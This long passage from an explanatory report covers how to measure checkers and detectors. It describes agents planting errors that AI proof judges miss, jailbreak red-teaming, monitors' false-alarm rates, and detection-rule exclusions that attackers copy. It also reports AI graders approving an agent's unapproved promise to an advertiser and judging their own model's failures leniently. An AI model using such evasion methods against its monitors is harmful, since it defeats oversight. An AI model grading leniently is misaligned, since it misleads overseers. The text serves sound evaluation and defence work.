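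False alarms, by contrast, make an attack look stronger than it is. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that the judge rated most successful came last after a correction for false alarms. That attack generates many answers and keeps the one that looks most harmful, which gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm.

### Whether misses or false alarms decide

Researchers disagree about which error makes a checker unusable. Eiras and colleagues worry most about misses, because a low count of harmful answers from a poor judge can create "a false sense of security". Young's results support that concern, since the LlamaGuard models accepted 97–99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5–21.8% of harmful ones. Abbasi and colleagues put more weight on false alarms, because real attacks are rare and staff who must read thousands of false alerts will stop reading them.

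False alarms matter because of the base rate, the share of bad items in the traffic. Axelsson applied this reasoning to intrusion detection in 2000. In the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They took a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879, which caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of harmless sessions, and calculated how it would perform if only 2% of sessions were attacks. At those rates, about 92% of its alarms would be false.

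Of 10,000 sessions, 200 would be attacks. The detector would catch 154 of them and raise 1,882 false alarms, so only 7.6% of its alarms would be right. The table compares this with a stricter setting that has a false-positive rate of 1% and catches 41.6% of attacks, the best average Tehabsim and colleagues found for an internal detector. The two settings come from different detectors and different attacks, so the comparison only illustrates the trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms.

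| Setting | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 154 | 46 | 1,882 | 7.6% |
| Strict | 83 | 117 | 98 | 46% |

The loose setting catches 71 more attacks and raises 1,784 more false alarms, or about 25 for each extra attack caught. It is worth using if missing an attack is more than 25 times as bad as raising a false alarm. That may well be true when an alarm only triggers a second automated check, but it is unlikely when a person has to spend half an hour on each alarm.

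The break-even point depends on the base rate. If 20% of sessions were attacks, the loose setting would add only two false alarms for each extra attack caught. At 0.1%, it would add about 500. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from people assuming different traffic and different consequences. To compare checkers despite this disagreement, Tehabsim and colleagues suggest fixing a false-positive rate that the operators can sustain and then reporting the detection rate for each family.

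Even then, the result depends on which harmless items the team used. The detector in the example flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. If 2% of all sessions were attacks, between 3.9% and 11.7% of the sessions it flagged would be attacks, depending on the mix of harmless sessions.

The AlignmentCheck monitor varied even more when it ran on the model Claude Sonnet 5.5. At the same base rate, about 32% of its alarms would be right on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift. Abbasi and colleagues therefore recommend stating which mixture of harmless items was used for every such figure. A team that doesn't know how common attacks are in its own traffic can repeat the calculation for several base rates. Abbasi and colleagues suggest a range from 1% to 10%.

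## Having someone try to get a bad case accepted

In the tests so far, nobody changed a bad case in response to the checker's verdict. Someone who wants a bad case accepted submits it, sees whether it passes, and changes it if it doesn't. To test a checker against this, a team has to commission an adaptive author, a person or program that writes adversarial cases and revises them in response to the checker's verdicts.

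### Terms to settle first

The number of cases that get through depends on the author's instructions as well as on the checker. So the team has to decide in advance what counts as bad, what the author knows, whether the author sees verdicts, and what the author's budget is.

The definition of a bad case has to be precise enough to classify borderline cases. For the invented credential scanner, a bad case could be any commit from which a stranger could recover a working key. That would include a key split across two lines, but not a key with four characters missing. If the engineers settle the definition only after seeing the results, they will be tempted to exclude whatever got past the scanner.

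The attacker's knowledge of the checker can matter a great deal. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested detectors of manipulated images, which have small changes that make a classifier name the wrong object. The attack program had access to each detector's scoring method and tried to lower the score. Four simple detectors accepted 97–100% of the images that had fooled the classifier. On one dataset, one of these detectors had an AUROC of 0.006 (guessing gives 0.5), meaning it almost always rated manipulated images as less suspicious than ordinary ones. A fifth detector, trained on attacks of this kind, accepted 51–57%, with a false-positive rate of about 5%.

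Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not report how an attack without this knowledge would have done, but *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares two attacks on a system with another detector. Its makers had reported that the system still handled 99% of images correctly under an attack aimed only at the classifier. When Zimmermann and colleagues aimed at both the classifier and the detector, the figure fell below 12%.

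A team that wants to know how a checker performs in the worst case should show the checker's code and settings to the person writing the bad cases. The team can also ask a second person to try, knowing only what an outsider would. If the second person gets far fewer bad cases accepted, the checker's protection probably depends on secrecy.

The person writing the bad cases should see at least as much of each verdict as a real opponent would. For example, anyone trying to get a key past GitHub's push protection learns after every attempt whether it worked.

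The budget can be a number of attempts, an amount of time or a sum of money. Even a small chance of success adds up over many attempts, so reporting that no bad case was accepted means little unless the team also reports how many attempts the author made.

### Keeping the author, the builder and the referee apart

Builders tend to be bad at attacking their own checkers. A builder who wants the checker to work may stop looking once an attack fails. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing defences against manipulated inputs soon turn out to be wrong. Zimmermann and colleagues examined 13 published defences, and stronger attacks broke all of them. The 13 were not a random sample, so this doesn't show how often defences fail, but all had passed peer review.

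Someone other than the case's author has to confirm that each case is bad, without using the checker. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), a model writes programming-contest inputs meant to expose wrong programs. An input counts only if it obeys the limits in the problem statement and a trusted reference solution handles it while the wrong program fails. *CodeHacker* (2026) also runs positive controls on the program that enforces those limits, giving it illegal inputs that it should refuse and legal ones that it should accept.

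### A worked example with judges of proofs

*Learning Strategies To Break Judges* (Shabadi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment built around this separation of roles. It tested two AI agents as judges of mathematical proofs, one running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and the other Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In the main experiment, each model also played all the other roles in its own runs.

The search for weaknesses went as follows:

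1. A mutator agent received a sound proof and put one logical error into it, along with any later edits the error required. It explained the error in a separate file.
2. A second agent read both versions and the explanation, and confirmed that the error was real and new. An error counted even if the theorem remained true.
3. The judge received only the problem and the altered proof. Its instructions were to list every error, however minor, and it had no time limit.
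4. Another agent compared the judge's list with the explanation. It counted a detection only if the judge had identified that particular error.
5. The mutator read the result and tried again, for 25 attempts on each proof.

Another agent then read all the attempts and wrote a guide of up to 20,000 characters on what had worked. The researchers froze the guide and gave it to new mutators, which worked on proofs not used in the search. Other mutators worked on the same proofs without the guide. Neither group saw any verdicts. Three separate judges reviewed each valid error.

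This last stage tests whether the successes reflect a more general weakness in the judge. An author who gets an error through on the 25th attempt has found a weakness, but it may be specific to that proof. If a frozen guide raises the miss rate on new proofs, the weakness is more general.

The researchers used four sets of texts. In each, half of the texts served for the search and the other half for the final test:

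| Dataset | Texts | Other errors listed per review, GPT judge | Minutes per review, GPT judge | Minutes per review, Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | 40 solutions to competition problems | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| GraduateCourses | 20 sets of proofs from MIT course notes | 16.9 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| OpenAI-TCS | 10 research manuscripts whose arguments also have versions for the proof checker Lean | 0.2 | 5.5 | 13.4 |
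| ArXivMath | 10 recent research papers | 6.0 | 3.7 | 9.6 |

On the unseen proofs, the GPT judge missed guided errors 1.5 times as often as unguided ones, and the Claude judge missed them 3.5 times as often. The guide raised the Claude judge's miss rate on all four datasets. For the GPT judge, the guide made little difference on the Olympiad and graduate texts, a clear difference on OpenAI-TCS, and a smaller one on ArXivMath.

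The judges also missed more errors in research-level texts. With guided and unguided errors combined, the GPT judge missed the planted error in 34 of 293 reviews of graduate texts (12%) and in at least 40 of 150 reviews of ArXivMath papers (27%). Differences in subject, style or familiarity might explain this, but length doesn't, because the texts in both sets average about ten thousand words. Each research-level test used only five manuscripts, and the pattern was less regular for the Claude judge, which missed no more errors on OpenAI-TCS than on the graduate texts.

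Giving the judges more time to reason helped only partly. The researchers resubmitted 12 errors that each model's judges had missed, this time at a higher reasoning setting. The GPT judge still missed about half. The Claude judge caught none, though two of its reviews ended without a result. These were among the hardest errors in the experiment, so these rates don't apply to the other errors.

In this study, a "miss" means that the judge failed to identify the planted error, even if it listed others, so a miss is not always a wrong acceptance. The GPT judge listed about 17 other errors per review of a graduate text, so a gate that rejects any proof with a listed error would still have stopped most of these proofs, and probably many of the unaltered originals too. On OpenAI-TCS, however, most of the GPT judge's reviews that missed the planted error listed no errors, so the same gate would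 have accepted those proofs.

### Telling a strong checker from a weak author

When someone fails to get a bad case past a checker, the checker may be strong or the attempts may have been weak. Zimmermann and colleagues distinguish the two for image classifiers by altering the defended system so that an input that fools it must exist, then testing whether the attack finds one.

1. They take an image and the limit on how much the attack may change it.
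2. They make some versions with changes well inside the limit and others with changes exactly at the limit.
3. They keep the network's inner layers but replace its last layer with a new one, trained to put the original image and the slightly changed versions in one class and the versions at the limit in another. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every version at the limit is a successful attack on the original image. If it can't, they skip the image.
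4. They run the original attack on the altered network and record whether it succeeds.

The share of images on which it succeeds is the test score, and they require at least 95%.

The original attacks on 11 of the 13 defences failed this test. In one case, the attack succeeded on only 4% of the images, although a successful attack was possible on all of them. The evaluation code had let part of the network change its behaviour during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of search steps from 20 to 75, and the attack then succeeded on every image. When they ran the repaired attack on the real defence, the share of images that the network still classified correctly fell from the reported 60% to 1% or less.

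Systems that include a detector need an extra test, because the altered system may rarely set the detector off, and an attack that ignores the detector could then pass. Zimmermann and colleagues add a reverse test, in which the attack must find an image that fools the classifier and also sets off the detector. An attack has to pass both tests. The attack that had ignored the detector scored 26% on the normal test and 63% on the reverse.

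The planted weakness also has to be hard enough to find. To measure this, Zimmermann and colleagues add a random author, which makes about as many attempts as the real one but chooses them blindly. If the random author does almost as well, the test is a poor measure of the real author's skill. They recommend starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the real author nearly always succeeds, then comparing it with the random author. If the real author doesn't succeed at any setting, its failure against the real checker isn't evidence that the checker is strong.

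Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the planted weakness was so easy to find that random attempts succeeded more than 75% of the time. In the other, the attack worked, but its users had given it the wrong goal. It tried to change the network's answer even when that answer was already wrong, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. The test could not expose this error because the altered networks always classify the original image correctly.

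Four of the stronger attacks failed the test but still broke the real defences. A low score is therefore a reason to doubt an author who found nothing, but a successful attack counts whatever its author scored.

The engineers with the credential scanner can adapt the idea by repairing the SendGrid rule in a copy of the scanner, then making the copy ignore keys that end in two hyphens. They give it to the author with the usual instructions and budget, but for this test they count made-up keys in the right format as bad. About 1 key in 4,096 ends in two hyphens, so an author who submits 100 random keys has only about a 2% chance of finding the gap. If the engineers kept the original fault, which affects keys that end in a single hyphen, 100 random keys would find it 79% of the time, and the engineers would learn little about the author.

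For a model judge, the team could add code that discards every objection of one kind, such as those about arithmetic. The altered judge would then accept any proof whose only fault is in the arithmetic. An author who can't find this weakness in the time available may also have overlooked weaknesses in the real judge.

### Wrong paths written in advance

A team with hundreds of small checks may not be able to assign an adaptive author to each. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that takes less work. The benchmark puts an AI agent through simulated workdays in 100 tasks, with 566 checks on what it must or must not do. Each task has a correct reference run and an average of 6.9 deliberately wrong paths, for a total of 690. Before the researchers use a task, the reference run must pass every check, and each wrong path must fail exactly the checks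 it was written to fail.

In one task, the agent works as a programming director at a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a show that matters to an advertiser. One check fails the agent if it offers the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager has agreed in writing. In the reference run, the agent says that the 9:00 airing is off and that the sales manager will call. In one wrong path, it promises a slot next Thursday at 9:30. The check would have a gap if it passed the promise, and it would be too strict if it failed the reference run.

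The wrong paths trigger 92.8% of the checks but don't show whether the remaining 41 or so can fail a run. The requirement to fail *exactly* the named checks matters because a bad example that breaks several rules at once can hide the fact that one of those rules doesn't work, as Hill's verifier showed.

*Screen2Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, reports that 32 of 40 faulty tasks from a baseline method had checks that accepted a wrong run. In 27 tasks the checks accepted unfinished work, and in 29 they accepted a wrong typed or selected value. *Screen2Bench* also requires checks to accept harmless variations of the correct run, such as independent clicks in a different order. Without that requirement, a team could pass the test just by making its checks stricter.

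Wrong paths do not adapt to the checker's verdicts, and they cover only mistakes that someone expected. Barres and colleagues had an AI agent search 99 CoworkerBench tasks for weaknesses after the tasks had passed this test and human reviewers had read them. The agent reported 367 weaknesses, and a separate quality-control team upheld 209. The upheld findings covered realism and fairness as well as wrong acceptances, so they don't give a miss rate for the checks. But they show that tasks can pass their makers' own tests and still have many faults.

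### Invalid cases and repeated ones

The quality-control team rejected 43% of the auditing agent's findings, including 38 of the 100 that the agent had labelled major. If a team skips this kind of review, invalid cases can dominate its results. Let *v* be the share of submitted cases that are really bad, and *m* the checker's true miss rate on them. If the checker rightly accepts all the others, the measured miss rate is

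*v*·*m* + (1 − *v*).

If the true miss rate *m* is 10% and 10% of the cases are invalid, the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1, or 19%, nearly double the true rate. More than half of the apparent misses would be invalid cases. A random sample of all the cases would suggest that only one in ten was invalid, so reviewers should concentrate on the cases the checker accepted.

In the study by Shabadi and colleagues, the agent that confirmed errors validated 392 of the 400 submitted in the GPT model's final test. The researchers inspected only ten of this agent's decisions for each model, all from the search stage. Even if all ten were right, the agent's error rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The researchers also checked their published examples by hand, but did not report a manual check of every miss.

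Repeated cases also distort the count. An author who has found one gap can produce hundreds of cases that use it, and the team may think it has found hundreds of faults. Shabadi and colleagues rewarded variety during the search. A mutator earned one point the first time the judge missed a new type of error, a quarter of a point for a new type that the judge caught, and nothing for repeating a success.

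The 392 valid errors in the final test included only 270 distinct ones. Each mutator worked in a fresh session and could not see what the others had tried, which probably explains many of the repeats. The published margins of error do not account for the repeats, so they are probably too narrow. A team can avoid this problem by grouping the cases by underlying fault and reporting the number of groups alongside the number of cases.

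### Authors who think like the builder

A test author who shares the builder's assumptions will tend to overlook the same mistakes. Barres and colleagues found a related effect when they asked five models whether an agent had handled its workday well, without showing them the checks. Four of the five objected to only 22–38% of the runs that had failed. Three of the five were also more lenient towards their own model. Relative to the rest of the group, their detection rates were 24 to 33 percentage points lower on its failures than on other models' failures.

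In two runs of the television task, one of the best agents offered the advertiser a slot without approval. Five models read each run three times, and all 30 readings concluded that the agent had handled the day well. In 19 of them, the model described the offer and approved of it. An author who shared that view would never submit the offer as a bad case. A precise definition of "bad" removes at least some of this problem. Given the written checks, two of the models that Barres and colleagues tested as graders agreed on 178 of 180 verdicts, and neither favoured its own model.

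The team can also use authors from different backgrounds. Shabadi and colleagues took 40 errors written against each model and gave them to the other model's judge. The GPT judge missed 22 of the Claude mutators' errors, and the Claude judge missed 10 of the GPT mutators' errors. These results show that some errors get past both models, but not which judge is better, since the two were tested on different errors. An author from one model family may still share blind spots with a judge from another, because companies often train their models on similar text. At least some of the authors should therefore be people from outside the team.

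### When found cases become frozen ones

Once an author gets a bad case past the checker, the team will want to repair the checker and save the case. The saved case is then a known-bad example and no longer tests the checker against an author who adapts.

Training a detector on some attacks can leave it vulnerable to others. The detector that Vashagh and Razavi-Far had trained on attacks accepted about the same share of images when they used two other attack methods with the same limit on the change to each pixel. When they limited the total change to the image instead, it accepted about 95% on two of the three datasets and 38% on the third. On the small images in the first two datasets, the new limit also allowed a larger total change than the old one, so the detector's unfamiliarity with this kind of attack may not be the only reason it accepted so many.

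Changing a checker to reject a bad case can also make it reject good ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens the tests in a benchmark of software repairs by writing wrong repairs that pass the existing tests, then adding tests that reject them. The new tests also have to accept correct repairs that differ from the reference solution.

For the final score, the team needs cases that played no part in the repair. Like Shabadi and colleagues, it can divide the source items in half before the author starts. The author works freely on the first half, and the team repairs the checker. The team then applies the frozen guide to the second half. Because that guide describes weaknesses the team has just tried to remove, the team also has a new author attack the repaired checker with full feedback. If the results lead to more repairs, the next score needs fresh items. Shabadi and colleagues have not yet tested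 whether changing a judge in response to their findings makes it more reliable.

### Cost and yield

The published figures give a rough idea of how much work this takes. Before the final test, each model's mutators made up to 1,000 attempts on 40 proofs. In the final test, the completed reviews took about 43 hours of running time for the GPT judge and 75 hours for the Claude judge. Many reviews could run at the same time, but these totals leave out the mutators and the agents that checked their work.

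The number of errors that got past a judge depended heavily on the material. On the three sets of long texts, the GPT judge's reviews took about 37 hours, and 55 of the 192 valid errors got past at least one of the three judges, or about one for every 40 minutes of GPT review time. On the Olympiad proofs, its reviews took about six hours, and only two distinct guided errors got past any judge. A team with a limited budget would learn more from the long texts, unless its judge will mostly review short competition proofs.

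The same reasoning suggests an order for spending the money. Wrong paths written in advance are cheap enough to use on every check, and they remove the easy faults that would otherwise use up the author's attempts. A planted weakness then shows whether the author is worth hiring for a longer search. The adaptive author comes last and concentrates on the checks where a wrong acceptance would do the most harm. When most new successes use a fault the team already knows about, the money is better spent on repairing the checker than on more attempts.

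If the author finds nothing, the number of attempts limits what the team can conclude. After *n* independent failures, the highest chance of success per attempt that is still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

If an author tries 25 times to get a bad case accepted and fails every time, the 95% upper confidence limit on their success rate is about 11%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 failures with no successes. The calculation assumes independent attempts, so it is only a guide when the author revises after each verdict. It also applies only to that author, with the same knowledge and methods. A more skilled author might succeed on the first attempt.

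## What a coverage claim must state

Once the invented company has run all these tests, its managers will want one number, such as "The scanner catches 94% of leaked credentials." Nobody outside the company could check that claim, because it doesn't specify which credentials it covers. A customer who tried the scanner on other credentials and found that it caught 70% would not have refuted the claim.

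A coverage claim gives the share of certain bad cases that a checker catches under certain conditions. To let someone else test it, the engineers have to supply nine facts:

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Which bad cases | "Credentials" could mean three providers' keys or every password in the code |
| How the team chose them | A statistical bound needs random choice, and hand-picked cases tend to be easy |
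| Who wrote them | Builders tend to think of the cases their own rules match |
| How many are independent | A thousand variants can be worth twenty separate cases |
| What the checker skipped | Dropping skipped items from the total raises the detection rate |
| The false-positive rate, and on which good items | A checker that refuses everything catches 100% |
| The version, with its rules, settings and any model | The next version may behave differently |
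| The date of the test | New kinds of bad case appear afterwards |
| Which changes end the claim | Readers will otherwise go on relying on it |

### What a clean result still allows

Suppose the scanner catches all of 50 keys drawn at random from those that programmers leak. Its true miss rate *m* may still be well above zero. The chance of catching all 50 is (1 − *m*)⁵⁰, which is 36% for a scanner that misses one key in 50. By convention, statisticians look for the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

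*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%.

The calculation is the same as for an author who fails 50 times in a row, so the engineers can state with 95% confidence that the scanner misses at most 5.8% of such keys. The 95% means that a team that always calculates its bounds this way will set them too low at most one time in 20.

A few misses raise the bound considerably when the sample is small:

| Random cases | Bound with no misses | With 1 miss | With 3 misses |
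|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 14.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

If a checker catches all 50 of 50 random cases, we can claim with 95% confidence that its catch rate is at least about 94%. To claim 99%, it must catch all of 299 random cases, and to claim 99.9%, all of almost 3,000.

Claims about several families at once need more cases. If a team tests a checker on 50 random cases from each of 20 families and it catches them all, the upper bound on the miss rate for any one family is 5.8%. But with 20 bounds, there is a good chance that at least one is too low. To claim that *every* family is below the bound, the team can divide the 5% chance of error by 20, which raises the bound to 1 − 0.0025^(1/50), or 11.3%. Lowering it to 5.8% again would take about 100 cases per family.

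### A thousand cases that count as twenty

Large test sets often come from a few templates. An engineer might write ten files, each leaking a key in a different way, and have a program make 100 variants of each by changing the key and the names around it. If the scanner catches all 1,000, the formula gives a bound of 0.3%. But the scanner probably treats variants of one template alike, so the later variants add little information.

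Statisticians measure this likeness with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the verdict on one variant is no guide to the verdict on another from the same template, and 1 if all variants of a template always get the same verdict. With *n* cases in groups of *k*, the effective number of independent cases is

*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5 within groups of 100, 1,000 variants are equivalent to about 20 independent ones (1,000 / 50.5). This raises the bound from 0.3% to 14%.

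| Correlation within a template | Effective number of cases | Bound on the miss rate with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 92 | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Generating more variants of the same ten templates barely helps, because with a correlation of 0.5 the effective number of cases cannot exceed 20. Spreading the same 1,000 cases over 100 templates would raise it to about 180 and lower the bound to 1.6%.

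Using the effective number in the formula for a bound is an approximation, and it requires an estimate of the correlation. A test with no misses can't provide one, because every verdict is the same. The team could estimate the correlation from an earlier version of the scanner that missed some cases. Otherwise, it can assume the worst case and count templates, which gives the 26% in the last row. The templates also have to be a fair sample of the ways keys leak.

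Dependence can also arise without templates. Xu notes that one request can produce several builds when the agent retries it. The builds in that study are therefore not fully independent, and its margins of error are not adjusted for this.

### Averages and attackers

Suppose a checker faces 20 families of bad case in equal numbers. It catches 99% of the cases in 19 families and none in the twentieth. Its average detection rate is

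(19 × 0.99 + 0) / 20 ≈ 94%.

With 100 random cases from each family, the 95% margin of error on that average would be about 0.4 percentage points, and a larger test would shrink it further. An attacker who knows about the twentieth family will get through every time by using it, and one who doesn't can try one case from each family and will succeed within 20 attempts.

If the team reports the lowest rate for any family next to the average, readers will see this gap, but the figures still won't cover a twenty-first family that nobody thought to test. More data of the same kind can't fix this, because the bound assumes that future cases will arrive in the same way as the test cases, and an attacker chooses which cases arrive.

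### Reporting effort

For attackers, the team should report effort: who tried to get a bad case accepted, with what access, for how long, and what they found. Computer Weekly reports that testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute looked for universal jailbreaks, which make a model answer almost any harmful question. The time they needed rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some sort of bypass, so a plain pass or fail would have hidden the improvement.

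Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a developer could build a claim on such times. Their example is hypothetical and concerns an AI assistant whose safeguards include classifiers and account bans:

1. Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. Members of a red team, people whose job is to get past the safeguards, try to have the assistant fulfil the requests. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards).
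3. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent on evasion.
4. The developer adjusts these curves for safeguards that it tested separately, then combines them.

Account bans show why the last step is needed. Constant bans would leave the red team little time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer doesn't enforce them in the main test. Instead, it tells the testers when they would have been banned and adds time to their scores. A separate red team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts.

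Such a curve is a cautious estimate only if the testers are at least as capable as the attackers they stand in for. Clymer and colleagues require testers to be more competent on average than the attackers, with competitive resources and good incentives. The attackers in their example are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, so the resulting claim would not cover an expert or a well-funded group.

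Real attackers may also spend far more time than any red team. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests compensating by giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a looser threshold. A tester who needs ten hours with access to the code might need much longer without it, so the team has to state what access testers had as well as how many hours they spent.

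To convert a number of hours into a level of risk, Clymer and colleagues estimate how long novices would be willing to spend on an attack and how likely they would be to succeed in that time. They do this for a world without the assistant and for one with the protected assistant, then take the difference. Some of the inputs are expert judgements collected by survey, so the final figure is much less certain than the measured curves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also says that relating the difficulty of an attack to overall risk needs more research. A developer that publishes a risk estimate should therefore also publish the curves behind it.

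Effort figures can also suddenly become obsolete, because they measure the hours the first person needs to find a jailbreak, and others can then copy it from a forum with almost no effort. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the red team therefore keeps working after release, searching social media and black markets for new methods. The developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets if their price falls to what a novice might pay.

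Attack results also need a clear denominator. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) defines the attack success rate as the share of *flagged* targets that an attacker can hide within a set budget. This measures the attack, since targets the detector already misses don't need hiding. But if a detector flags 10 of 100 attacks and an attacker can hide five of those 10, the attack success rate is 50% even though 95 of the 100 attacks get through. If the detector flags nothing, the rate is undefined because its denominator is zero.

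The same paper warns about attacks that can't run against a particular design. Evaluators should report that such an attack did not apply, and should not count the inability to run it as evidence of robustness.

### Coverage by counting rules

Many security teams claim coverage without measuring a detection rate. They use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, such as creating a scheduled task on a victim's computer. Teams label each detection rule with the technique it is meant to detect, and their "coverage" is the share of techniques that have at least one rule.

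Virkud, Inam and colleagues, in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, examined the rules of three commercial products as of October 2022. ATT&CK then listed 191 techniques, and the products covered between 48% and 55% of them. Two of the products, Splunk and Elastic, also gave each rule a risk score. When only high-risk rules were counted, Splunk's coverage fell from 52% to 25% and Elastic's from 48% to 26%. Analysts tend to deal with high-risk alerts first, so much of the two products' coverage came from rules whose alerts analysts might never read.

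The count is also a poor guide to how well a product detects any one technique. Roughly one technique in ten had a single rule, while Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, and all of these techniques would be green. One Splunk rule, which checks for certain system programs starting the PowerShell command tool, was labeled with six techniques.

Products also label the same threat differently. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as particular malware or hacking groups, named in the rules of at least two products. The products often gave the same threat different technique labels, each defensible. Two products can therefore both be marked as covering a technique but detect different attacks.

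Aiming for a fully green chart could make a product worse. Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products. For 21 of these, Virkud and colleagues judged the known detection methods ineffective, often because they would raise too many false alarms. One of the 21 is browsing the victim's website for information, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary visit. A vendor could turn that technique green by adding a rule, but customers wouldn't want to switch it on.

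Virkud and colleagues conclude that ATT&CK is useful for explaining alerts but a poor measure of what a product detects. Yet in a 2020 survey they cite, 57% of security professionals used it to judge the products they had deployed.

The chart described in Elastic's *MITRE coverage* counts the enabled rules for each technique by default. An engineer can therefore darken a cell by enabling a rule that has never fired. Three of the 13 checks in Xu's suite never fired, and Xu's comment that "an inventory of checks is not evidence about a gate" applies to the chart too.

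Elastic (2025) describes two similar-sounding targets in *2025 State of Detection Engineering at Elastic*. The company aims for "100% coverage" of its endpoint rules by test scripts, meaning that every rule has a script to trigger it. It also aims to detect at least 99% of the malicious files in a feed of more than 500 samples a day. Meeting the first target shows that each rule can fire on a case written for it. Meeting the second is much stronger evidence about real malware because the samples keep changing, although it covers only the malware that reaches the feed.

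Elastic's third target is for fewer than 1% of computers to raise an alert. The text says the rate stayed well below 1% every month, but the accompanying chart shows several months above that, with a high of 1.93%. Readers could notice the discrepancy only because Elastic published the monthly figures.

### Scoring how easily an attacker can evade a rule

MITRE has tried to improve on the green chart. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), which is part of MITRE, released a method called Summiting the Pyramid in 2023. It scores a rule by its robustness, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Definitions* page describes as the effort an adversary needs to evade it. The score has five levels:

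| Level | What the rule looks for |
|---|---|
| 1 | Values that an attacker can change trivially, such as a file's digital fingerprint |
| 2 | Signs of a tool that the attacker brings along |
| 3 | Signs of a tool that was already on the victim's system |
| 4 | Behaviour that some ways of carrying out the technique require |
| 5 | Behaviour that the technique itself requires |

A second scale ranks sources of log data by how hard they are for an attacker to avoid. For example, a rule might look for the text of the command that creates a scheduled task. An attacker can evade it by creating the task without the command line. A rule that looks for the event Windows records when a new task appears is harder to evade.

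*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) adds a measure called implementation coverage. An implementation is a distinct way of carrying out a technique. For example, an attacker can create a scheduled task through PowerShell, with a dedicated command, or by changing the Windows registry directly. If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules detect two, the team reports 2/8. MITRE's calculator computes this fraction from the text of the rules, along with scores for robustness and precision.

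"2/8" is a better claim than a green cell because others can inspect the eight methods it counts. It doesn't mean that the checker detects 25% of attacks, since attackers don't use the eight methods equally often, and an attacker who knows the rules will use one of the other six. The catalogue of implementations also omits methods that nobody has published, because it comes from published examples and tests, which a language model broke down into steps.

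The calculator also reads rules without running them, so it can't show that the logs arrive, that the rule fires, or that its alert reaches anyone. Its robustness scores come from a table of standard values for each type of log data, so they are predictions of how much effort evasion would take. A team could test these predictions by having an adaptive author try to evade a level 2 rule and a level 5 rule, then comparing the hours spent on each.

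### What ends a claim

A new version of the checker calls for new tests. Smaller edits can also make a coverage claim false, especially exclusions, which engineers add to a rule to stop false alarms. Virkud and colleagues print a Carbon Black rule that detects attackers clearing a computer's logs. The rule ignores commands containing either of two strings that appear in legitimate use, so it would miss an attacker's command that contained one of them.

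*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exclusions accumulate in collections of detection rules and stay there, reducing coverage. It also cites interviews and fieldwork in which security staff described narrowing rules under pressure and rarely revisiting them. Each exclusion may be reasonable, but a detection rate measured before 20 of them were added no longer applies to the current rule.

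Attackers look for these exceptions. Elastic, which publishes its rules, has seen attack tools imitate the exclusions in them. Its engineers planned to copy important rules, with fewer exclusions, into a second product where customers expect more false alarms.

A claim can also become outdated even if the checker doesn't change. A provider may change the format of its keys, programmers may start using a new type of file, or someone may publish a way to evade the scanner. The engineers should list the changes they can foresee and give the claim an end date to allow for those they can't.

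### The UK principles for misuse safeguards

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out a process for developers of advanced AI models. It concerns safeguards that stop users from getting harmful information or actions from a model, and many of these are checkers. The principles are recommendations, with five steps:

1. **State the requirements.** The developer turns a policy, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards must prevent it. The requirement should name the attackers it covers and any assumptions.
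2. **Describe the safeguards.** These include safeguards within the system, controls on who gets access, and maintenance that keeps both effective.
3. **Document the evidence.** This can include red-team exercises, tests on existing data sets and automated attacks. Third parties should either gather evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
4. **Plan regular reassessment,** because new jailbreaks appear after release.
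5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient,** and write a justification. The institute sees value in having third parties review it and in publishing a version, redacted if necessary.

Claims based on counting rules most obviously lack the first step. "The scanner stops leaked keys" could refer to leaks by a careless programmer or by an employee smuggling a key out on purpose, and evidence that it stops one is weak evidence that it stops the other. The steps set no pass mark, such as a minimum detection rate or number of red-team hours. The developer also makes the final decision, so the independence of the outside reviewers matters a lot.

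### The scanner's record

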